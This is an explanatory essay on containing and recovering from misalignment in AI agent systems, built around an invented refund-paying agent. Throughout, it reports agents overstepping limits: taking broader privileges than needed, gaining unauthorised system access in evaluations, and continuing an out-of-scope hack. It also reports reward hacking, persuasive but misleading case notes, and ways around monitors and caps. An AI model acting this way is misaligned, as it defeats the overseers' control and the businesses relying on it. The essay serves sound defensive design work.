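# Designing AI agent systems to contain misalignment and recover from it

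## What resilience means in a system of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools or machinery to complete a task with little step-by-step direction. It can issue a payment, change a file or hand part of the task to another agent. An agent system consists of several agents working together and the tools, records, permissions and people around them.

A system of AI agents is resilient if, when something goes wrong despite training and testing before deployment, it limits the harm, continues its essential work and recovers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, made societal resilience a separate pillar of AI safety because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. The same reasoning applies within a single company's agent system,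 where the designer has far more control over what each agent can access.

Misalignment means that an agent competently pursues something other than what the people it serves want or would accept. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that some people use the word for any departure from a stated target and others for any harmful outcome. But an aligned agent can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none. If every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, nobody can test whether a given agent is misaligned. Großmann would rather follow negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. Designers would then need to decide in advance what they want from each agent. Großmann doubts that anyone can do this for human values in general, which conflict and change, but accepts that it can work for narrow tasks.

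### An invented example: the refund team

Suppose an online shop uses a team of agents to handle 1,000 refunds a day, averaging $40. One agent reads the customer's message, another looks up the order, and a payment agent decides the claim and sends the money. All of them read from and write to a shared case file.

The shop wants correct decisions, but the payment agent has come to value closing cases over deciding them correctly. ("Value" here means a settled pattern in its choices and implies nothing about feelings.) Customers who get their money stop writing, while those who are refused tend to argue, which keeps the case open. So the agent pays when in doubt. It wrongly pays 50 claims a day at $40 each, which costs the shop $2,000 a day. That loss won't ruin a business of this size, which is partly why it could go on for weeks.

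*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists a close relative of this behaviour, reward hacking, among the ways models go wrong. In reward hacking, a model exploits the literal criteria for judging a task and violates the task's spirit. People do this too. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Leveson describes industries that rewarded groups of workers for having the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups reported fewer incidents, and serious accidents increased.

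### From fault to error to failure

Engineers had terms for such problems long before AI agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

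A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is inevitable. A fault that currently produces no error is dormant. An error may never affect anyone outside the system, either because something overwrites it or because the system never uses that part of its state.

In the shop, the fault is the payment agent's preference for closing cases. It is dormant on most claims, because paying a valid claim is correct and also closes the case. A doubtful claim activates the fault, and the error occurs when the agent wrongly marks the case "approved". The error becomes a failure when the shop pays the claim. Until then, a second check or an hour's delay could still stop the payment.

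The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When one component fails, any component that relies on its output receives a fault from outside. Suppose a stock-ordering agent reads the refund records to judge which products are defective. The 50 false refunds reach it as bad data, and it may stop ordering a product that works.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the function a system should perform, which its written specification may misdescribe. A service can then meet its specification and still be unacceptable, because the fault is in the specification. If the shop's manager had told the agents to close every case by evening, whatever it took, the payment agent would be following instructions, and retraining it would be the wrong repair. People may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, and may disagree about whether it counts as one.

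Misalignment is hard to classify in this scheme. The payment agent's preference arose during development, and the people involved meant no harm, so it belongs with ordinary software bugs. But in operation the agent behaves more like a corrupt insider, whom Avižienis and colleagues list among intruders. They partly anticipated this kind of problem. Among the challenges that might arrive unannounced, they mention "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

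### Robustness, fault tolerance and resilience

A hospital's electricity supply shows how these three ideas differ. Robustness is the capacity to keep working despite outside disturbances. For example, surge protectors keep the heart monitors running when lightning sends a spike down the line. Fault tolerance is the capacity to avoid a failure when a fault is already present. If the main transformer burns out, a backup generator keeps the wards powered.

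Resilience also covers how a hospital copes when its generator fails during a power cut. Staff pump air into patients' lungs by hand, postpone operations and move the sickest people elsewhere, while electricians reconnect the most important circuits first. The service is much worse than usual, but nobody dies, and the hospital is back to normal within days.

Woods (2015) sorted the technical meanings of "resilience" into four groups. One is robustness under another name, and another is rebound, the return to normal after a shock. The researchers who founded resilience engineering, a branch of safety research, wanted something more than either. According to the publisher's summary of the collection *Resilience Engineering*, they hold that failure results from the adaptations people must make to cope with a complex world, rather than from breakdown. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*,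 Hollnagel therefore calls a system resilient if it can adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance and so continue to perform as required. To do this, it must be able to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn.

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, treats brittleness as the opposite of resilience. A brittle system performs well up to some boundary and collapses past it, while a resilient one can keep working beyond it by changing its priorities and drawing on new resources, as an emergency room does after a mass-casualty accident. Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, because staff see bottlenecks coming and quietly fill the gaps. A shop that replaces its refund clerks with agents may therefore lose slack that its managers didn't know it had.

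Leveson defines resilience as the ability of the whole system, including its people and organisation, to maintain its safety constraints when something behaves in an unplanned way. She criticises Hollnagel's approach as too vague to build anything with. According to the blog post *safe by design* (2020), the disagreement is about how far to rely on people. Leveson regards dependence on human adaptation as itself dangerous and a sign that the designers have not controlled the hazards. Many others in the field regard it as inevitable because every design is incomplete.

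She wants to keep people in the system and design it to equip them, and she takes three requirements from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. People must be able to tell that something is wrong, have accurate information about the state of the system while there is still time to act, and have some way to intervene, the simplest being an "undo" button. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, well-trained operators had neither information nor controls after the tsunami because the electrical equipment they needed was in a basement that flooded immediately.

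Leveson's argument is stronger for agent systems. People adapt too slowly, since the team processes about 40 more refunds in the hour a clerk spends investigating an odd one. Leaving the agents to adapt doesn't solve this, because an agent's judgement may itself be at fault. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that adjusts its behaviour after a mistake may create new vulnerabilities, and that removing people from the process for efficiency risks letting agents drift from their purpose. Woods is still right that no designer foresees everything, so the system must keep some capacity to improvise.

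### Five tasks, from limiting damage to repair

An agent system needs limits on damage before anything goes wrong. For example, a shop might cap how much its payment agent can pay out in a day. When the agent misbehaves, someone has to notice. The system should then degrade safely, which means losing performance gradually and without causing new harm. The shop might let software pay small, clearly valid claims while staff decide the rest.

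The remaining two tasks, restoring the world and repairing the agent, are easy to confuse. Restoring the world means recovering the money and correcting the accounts and stock orders. Repairing the agent means dealing with the preference that caused the payments. The shop needs to do both, because even perfect retraining won't recover the $2,000 lost on each bad day so far, and if the shop recovers all the money but leaves the agent unchanged, the agent will wrongly pay 50 more claims tomorrow. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction in ordinary computing between handling errors and handling faults.

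Limits come first because they can be set without knowing the cause of a failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way the ship might sink. Likewise, the shop can cap payments without knowing whether its agent values speed too highly, has misread the policy or has fallen for a fraud. Unlike a sinking ship, though, a capable agent might look for a way around the safeguard.

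Leveson ranks reducing the impact of a hazard below eliminating the hazard or making it rarer, though she usually recommends doing both. By that ranking, containment is a backup to good training, and it is worthwhile only if some misalignment is likely to survive training.

### How a misaligned agent differs from a broken part

A broken part usually stops or does its job badly. Engineers design some components to stop producing output when they fail, because missing output does less damage than wrong output. But a misaligned agent keeps working competently. The payment agent reads claims accurately, fills in every form and never misses a day. Leveson illustrates why reliability is not safety with a gun, which fires as dependably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert.

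Conventional engineered systems can also cause harm without a broken part. Thomas (2016) cites the battery fires on Boeing's 787 airliner, where the system shut down various electronics, including the ventilation needed to direct smoke out of the cabin. The software met all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Unlike that software, AI agents can search for another route when something blocks them. Großmann quotes an inquiry by the AI evaluation organisation METR into the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and concluded that they should continue.

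Misalignment can also occur without producing an error signal. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a detector reports from those that go unreported, and the wrong refunds go unreported. Each has a genuine order number, an ordinary amount and a note explaining the decision. A dashboard of closed cases and response times would show an improvement. The case file is also poor evidence because the payment agent writes part of it, and *Alignment Forecasting* also lists deception and presenting uncertain conclusions as certain as forms of misalignment.

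The shop therefore needs information that the agent does not control. A clerk could recheck 20 of the day's 1,000 cases, chosen at random. With 5 percent of cases wrong, the sample would contain one wrong refund on average, and at least one on roughly two days out of three. The recheck helps only if the clerk can recognise a wrong refund on sight, which is harder when the agent has written a persuasive note.

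Copies of an AI model make matters worse because they share everything they learned in training. Duplicating hardware protects well against physical faults because, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, hardware components fail independently. Two identical pumps, for example, seldom wear out on the same day. Duplication does not protect against a repeatable design fault, which every identical copy contains. Engineers need separately designed versions for that. If the shop has a second agent on the same model check the payment agent's decisions, the checker is likely to approve many of the same doubtful claims, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but with agents a company can easily use one model for the work, the checking and the monitoring.

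Finally, the flaw can outlast the agent. Unlike a worn bearing, an agent can pass its flaw to its replacement through anything it writes for others to read. For example, if the refund agents treat old decisions in the case file as precedents, each wrong approval makes the payment agent, and any agent that replaces it, more likely to approve another refund wrongly.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large study of faults in real agent software, found that failures rarely stay within one component. It covers software faults in general, so it is better evidence that channels between components exist than that wrong goals spread through them. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines wrong behaviour in agents built on large language models. In one of its 20 scenarios, an agent deletes something without authority and openly reports having done it. The paper's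 full title includes the claim that auditing or disabling memory "is not enough". At the least, a shop that retires its payment agent also has to check the case file and anything other agents have copied from it.

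## Why designers expect some misalignment, and when it is tolerable

Arguments for expecting some misalignment to survive training are based on disagreement about values, the number of tasks agents carry out, and the mathematics of computation. None of them shows that the misalignment will be serious.

### Disputed values and conflicting interests

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that full alignment with human values is impossible both in theory and in practice. Someone has to choose the values, and not everyone can take part. A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one is likely to contain conflicts. Values also change over time. Developers then have to teach a machine the chosen values, including all their exceptions and background assumptions, and may fail.

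Of these difficulties, only teaching an agent values concerns whether it departs from the ones its makers chose. Even if the agent followed those values perfectly, people could still dispute which values were chosen and who chose them. There is less to dispute when the task is narrow, since a shop can write its own refund policy on one page and easily change it. Teaching can fail even on a narrow task. In the earlier example, the payment agent came to value closing cases even though nobody disagreed about what a valid refund was.

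Conflicting interests are harder to avoid, even in narrow tasks. If a customer with a doubtful claim wants $40 and the shop wants to keep it, no decision satisfies both. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, develops this point using an economic framework in which a "principal" delegates work to an "agent". A system can have a perfectly specified objective and be transparent about what it does, yet serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix therefore proposes asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

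When a system has several agents, each may represent a different party. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine agents delivering medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. If only one helicopter is available, at least one agent will disappoint the party it represents.

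The logic is sound, but conflicting wants don't always make misalignment unavoidable. People who can't all have what they want may still accept a rule for deciding between them, such as a returns policy that customers can read before they buy. An agent that applies such a rule faithfully isn't misaligned in the sense used here, even when a customer dislikes the result.

### Rare behaviour over many tasks

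Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of misbehaving in a particular way on each task, independently of the other tasks. The probability that it avoids this on all *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the misbehaviour occurs at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, this probability is 63 percent over a million tasks and 99.995 percent over ten million. The refund team, at 1,000 claims a day, would need almost three years to reach a million, while a popular chatbot receives that many messages within minutes.

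The average number of occurrences, *np*, is easy to mistake for the probability of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They describe a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37 percent of days.

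Real tasks are rarely independent. For example, a faulty batch of kettles may lead to many doubtful refund claims at once, and the payment agent would then get many of them wrong together. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering makes a month without errors more likely but increases the number of errors on the worst days.

Tasks also differ in how much risk they carry. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one occurrence becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few unusually risky queries often contribute most of the total risk, and a small test may contain none of them.

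Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst queries would be. They first estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They then converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores tend to lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to much rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

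When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for dangerous chemical recipes, were within a factor of ten of the truth. To test forecasts of misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, each with its own job and personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. They acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

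Later tests gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when each was asked once, but with 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts. Forecasts based on 30 percent of a larger set of queries predicted the worst risks in the remaining 70 percent well. However, that set consisted of 25 rewordings of each request, split at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably variants of ones already tested. Wording also matters a great deal, since one innocent rephrasing raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from under one in a million to 19 percent.

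In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasting method on real user messages marked as toxic, and it underestimated the worst risk for all eleven models. A test set may lack a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a password-guarding game and a simple simulated maze, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

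For more common behaviour, developers can do better by replaying real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company had new models answer users' past messages, then compared the results with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across several releases, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors could be roughly ten times larger. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If each task were a single message, behaviour at that rate would still occur about five times on average in a million tasks, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one occurrence.

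The argument from scale is therefore strong but limited. The formula does not account for severity, so it gives the same result for an agent that writes a rude note once in a million tasks as for one that empties the company's bank account at the same rate. Much of the evidence also concerns models complying with harmful requests, which is different from an agent pursuing an unwanted goal of its own.

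### What an impossibility theorem shows

A stronger claim is that nobody can ever be certain an agent is aligned. One basis for it is Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose an auditor had a method that could always tell whether a program would ever pay a false claim. For any program P, one could write an agent that runs P to the end and then pays a false claim. This agent pays if and only if P finishes, so the auditor could use the method to tell whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the auditor's method cannot exist.

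The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the auditor must give a correct yes or no about every possible program. Neither assumption has to hold in practice. If the shop stops each agent after a fixed number of steps, the auditor can in principle check every case, although there may be far too many. If the auditor may answer "not sure", the shop can reject any agent that gets that answer, since it needs only one that passes. The theorem also doesn't rule out aligned agents, such as a program that never pays a false claim because it sends every claim to a clerk.

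Schwarzer and Niekum describe a more practical limit. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare behaviour. This limit depends on the model, so they try to change the model instead of looking for a better forecaster.

### How far better training can go

A system can be imperfectly aligned without being seriously misaligned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the parts of a system need goals that are only sufficiently aligned with its overall purpose, and that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it higher up. For example, a shop that pays some bad refunds may still control its budget. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well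 aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Training can also make serious misbehaviour much rarer. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and training on more of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

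Another set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on close copies of the test had not reduced misalignment on such audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of relying on a test that developers have trained for. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

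These dilemmas were designed to elicit misbehaviour, so 1 percent isn't the model's everyday rate. Still, by the formula above, an agent that misbehaved at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 such situations.

Lindsey (2026), writing at the same company seven months later, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly. Their results show that better generalization is possible, but not how reliably developers can achieve it.

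Findings conflict more sharply about training models on documents that describe how AI should behave. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories of well-behaved AIs, and reported that such gains lasted through later training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. Whether those documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AI made little difference on OpenAI's chat and agent tests. The two groups used different models and documents, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear.

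Automation may speed up the search for better alignment methods. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models and improved their scores on benchmarks for all ten kinds of failure it worked on. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The most direct reason to expect some misalignment is that it has already survived training. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another case of unauthorised actions in August. Evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security as a cause, along with two alignment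 problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both problems contributed even though the company had already described them in its documentation for earlier models.

### When the remaining risk is tolerable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after training and other precautions. Van Lier and colleagues would accept it only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment.

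To limit the risk, designers have to put credible bounds on the harm, which takes more than showing that a failure is improbable. They also have to consider how many people could suffer, how vulnerable those people are, how long the effects would last, whether anyone could reverse them, and whether small harms could add up. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair, while a catastrophic or irreversible one may be intolerable even if it is very unlikely.

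The second condition concerns who bears the risk. When the payment agent wrongly pays claims, the shop bears the loss. If it wrongly refused the same number of valid claims instead, the total loss would be the same, but it would fall on customers, who never agreed to take that risk. Their continuing to shop there wouldn't show that they accept it, since they may not know about the risk or may have no alternative. The risk would be easier to justify if the shop told customers that an agent decides their claims and let them appeal to a clerk who could pay them promptly.

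The judgement that an agent's misalignment is tolerable must be open to revision, because circumstances change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that has begun to burn children as summers get hotter. A shop should likewise reconsider its payment agent if the shop starts selling medical devices, handles ten times as many claims or switches to a new model. Withdrawing the agent must be a possible outcome of the review.

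None of these conditions follows from the fact that some misalignment is inevitable. That is true of a payment agent with a daily limit and of one with access to the whole bank account, so it can't justify choosing the second. An agent's mistakes are also inevitable only if someone deploys it, and a company that can't credibly limit the harm can decide not to.

The EU's AI Act already requires this kind of judgement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), providers must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is judged acceptable. The overall risk matters because hazards that are tolerable individually may not be tolerable together. But van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't fully determine how to decide what is acceptable. Their test is one proposal for deciding this, and it has no legal force. It would be most demanding for a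 provider that considered only the size of the risk, not who would bear it.

Van Lier and colleagues wrote their test for robots that keep learning after deployment, and leave systems based on language models to future work. They compare such robots to animals. Nobody can predict everything a dog will do, but its body and surroundings limit what it can do, so its owner can build a suitable fence. A software agent has no body, so its reach depends on the tools, permissions and budgets that people give it, and on whether it can find a way around them.

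## Limiting what one agent can damage

A containment boundary is a limit that a fault's effects are not supposed to cross, such as a permission, a budget or a separation between machines. Engineers built such boundaries into aircraft and cloud services long before AI agents existed, and most limits on agents have a counterpart in those systems.

### From flight computers to payment agents

An aircraft carries several flight computers so that the others can continue when one fails, but this only helps if the failure doesn't spread. In *A design approach for ultrareliable real-time systems*, Harper, Alger and Lala (1991) therefore grouped components into fault-containment regions. A region keeps working correctly despite any logical or electrical fault outside it, and no fault inside it can make hardware outside it fail. Separate power supplies, for example, prevent a short circuit in one computer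 from shutting down the next. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* lists the definitions of these regions among the evidence NASA needs when it reviews a spacecraft's design.

A faulty region can still send out wrong data. Detecting this takes a separate, independent region, according to *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014). In the refund example, the shop therefore shouldn't calculate the day's payouts from the case file, because the payment agent writes part of it. The shop's bank can total the payouts and refuse any that would exceed the limit.

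Cloud engineers contain failures with "bulkheads", named after the watertight walls that confine a leak to one part of a ship. They give different functions separate pools of computing capacity, so that an overloaded search page can't slow down the checkout. They also divide customers among "cells", each a complete copy of the service with its own servers and database. With ten equal cells, a bad update affects a tenth of the customers if the operator installs it in one cell, but everyone if the operator installs it in all ten at once.

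Agents have no such natural separation, since many can run on the same servers and use the same accounts. Designers have to create it, mostly through permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels for applying least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The shop could give its payment agent no general banking tool, only a refund tool that works while a claim is open. The tool could send refunds only to the original card, cap them at the order's price, and hide card numbers from the agent. The shop could also give any helper the agent calls on less access than the agent has.

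These limits are easier to enforce when the agent has separate credentials, the passwords or digital tokens that prove a right to access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with fewer rights that lasts for one session. People can revoke this token without locking out the user. *Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further and proposes withdrawing each temporary permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that justified it.

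Isolation can also hide a problem. Anthropic found that the virtual machine kept out its business customers' security software, so that software could no longer monitor the agent. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

### A simple model of loss

Suppose an agent takes *r* harmful actions a day, each causing harm *h*, and *T* days pass before the harm stops. The loss is about

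*L* = *r* × *h* × *T*

and no more than any hard cap on the total. In the refund example, 50 wrong payments a day at $40 each cost the shop $10,000 if nobody notices for five days.

The team handles about $40,000 of refunds a day, so the shop might have its bank refuse payouts beyond $45,000 a day, which leaves room for busy days. If a bad update made the agent pay every claim ten times over, the cap would limit payouts to $45,000 a day, when the shop could otherwise lose hundreds of thousands.

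But the cap doesn't stop the $2,000 daily leak, which is already part of the normal total. After 30 days the leak has cost $60,000, more than the cap allows to be lost in any single day. Lowering the cap enough to save $2,000 a day would mostly turn away customers with valid claims, because the cap applies to the total paid, whether or not the claims are valid. Caps are therefore a good defence against large, sudden losses, but slow misalignment requires other means.

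A daily cap also limits only one day's loss. If the bank resets it every midnight and nobody reacts, five days of runaway payments could cost $225,000. An agent that reaches the cap should therefore be suspended until someone has investigated. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends automatic cutoffs and monitoring that detects agents exceeding their expected limits. Rate limits give staff time to respond. Refunds average about $1,700 an hour, so an hourly limit of $4,000 leaves room for ordinary refunds, and a clerk who stops a runaway agent within the hour prevents most of the day's possible loss.

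For the slow leak, the shop can reduce *T* by rechecking cases. The clerk who rechecks 20 random cases a day would find the first wrong refund after 1.6 days on average. If the shop suspended the agent then, the expected loss would be about $3,100 instead of $10,000. But the shop might dismiss one bad refund as an ordinary mistake, so the delay would probably be longer.

Staged deployment reduces *r*. Software companies give a new version to a small share of users first, which they call a canary release. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends this practice for AI models. If the new payment agent handled 5 percent of claims, it would wrongly pay two or three a day and lose about $500 over five days. The clerk's 20 checks would cover 40 percent of the agent's cases instead of 2 percent, so they would be at least as likely to find a wrong refund as under full deployment.

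The shop can learn little about rare faults from a small trial. At 50 claims a day, a fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would take 200 days on average to appear. The trial also has to include difficult claims, since the payment agent's preference for closing cases does no harm on easy ones.

The model's assumptions that harm is money and the rate is fixed don't always hold. The false refund records may keep distorting stock orders after the agent has stopped, so *T* has to run until the harm ends. A capable agent might also respond to a cap, for example by making many small payments instead of a few large ones.

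### How often agents use more access than they need

Limiting permissions matters most if agents use access they don't need, and recent tests show that many do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30 percent of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones, while three others did so in under 10 percent.

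Failed attempts made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two. A permission that an agent doesn't use while its ordinary tools work may therefore become dangerous during an outage.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, found higher rates in email, online shopping and file management. Ten models first chose from a list of "skills", written instructions that describe a kind of task and its limits. In 36 to 53 percent of cases, they chose a skill with more access than necessary or gave no usable answer. When given a skill and asked which tools to use, they failed in 45 to 67 percent of cases. The models only named their choices and didn't act on them. Many of the requests also made the broader option tempting, for example because it needed fewer details, so these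 figures don't estimate how often agents overreach in everyday work.

In real work, an agent can choose broader access than its task requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the action.

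It is much less clear how often such mistakes cause damage. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, a security company that sells protection against AI risks, advertises 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. The list is useful as a source of leads, but anyone using it should find the first-hand report of each case and check what access the agent had and whether the same event, such as a well-known database deletion, appears twice.

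Telling agents how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added such labels to the same 544 tasks. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better, raising the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 19 to 51 percent. Because an agent can ignore both, Parkinson and colleagues recommend them only as an addition to enforced limits.

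### What narrower access costs

Restraint can also leave tasks unfinished. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without extra instructions it completed only 20 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, although a second attempt would have worked.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how enforced limits affected 12 coding agents across 89 tasks. The strictest policy restricted internet access to an approved list, made most system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

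The policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent, mainly because agents ran out of time or produced wrong solutions. About 84 percent of the additional failures came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. Success on those tasks fell from 70 to 55 percent, while it hardly changed on the remaining 50. A company can therefore predict much of the drop in success by running known solutions under a new policy before deploying agents. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

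Matching permissions to each task removes far more access than matching them to a job role, but it makes more mistakes. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested both on an invented company with six departments. Limits for each department removed 28 percent of the available access, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84 percent. However, the model withheld a necessary permission in 21 of 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should do so in fewer than 10.

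Sometimes several different sets of permissions are each just enough for a task. For instance, an agent might be able to find a meeting's time by reading either the calendar or the mailbox. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services and found such alternatives for about 30 percent of tasks on Microsoft's Graph service and 3 percent of Google's. Someone has to decide which access is less dangerous, and the paper recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the agent's access.

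### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A system that checks each action separately can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit, which the system can detect only if it keeps a running total.

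The total also has to cover everything that draws on the same money. If the shop runs five copies of its payment agent and gives each a $45,000 cap, together they can pay out $225,000 a day. Permissions can combine similarly. If one agent may change customers' bank details and another may send refunds, together they can send money to the wrong account, though neither could alone.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that in 22 of 60 runs, a live agent took steps that were individually permitted but together exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that also considered how the actions combined prevented all the violations.

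Even a complete record of one case isn't always enough to show that an agent broke a rule. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to consider a customer's postcode. Two customers submit identical borderline claims from different postcodes, and the agent pays one and refuses the other. Either decision would be acceptable alone, but the rule requires the same decision whenever the permitted information is the same. Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that examines one case at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of such a rule, however intelligent it is, because it would have to flag a case that is acceptable by itself.

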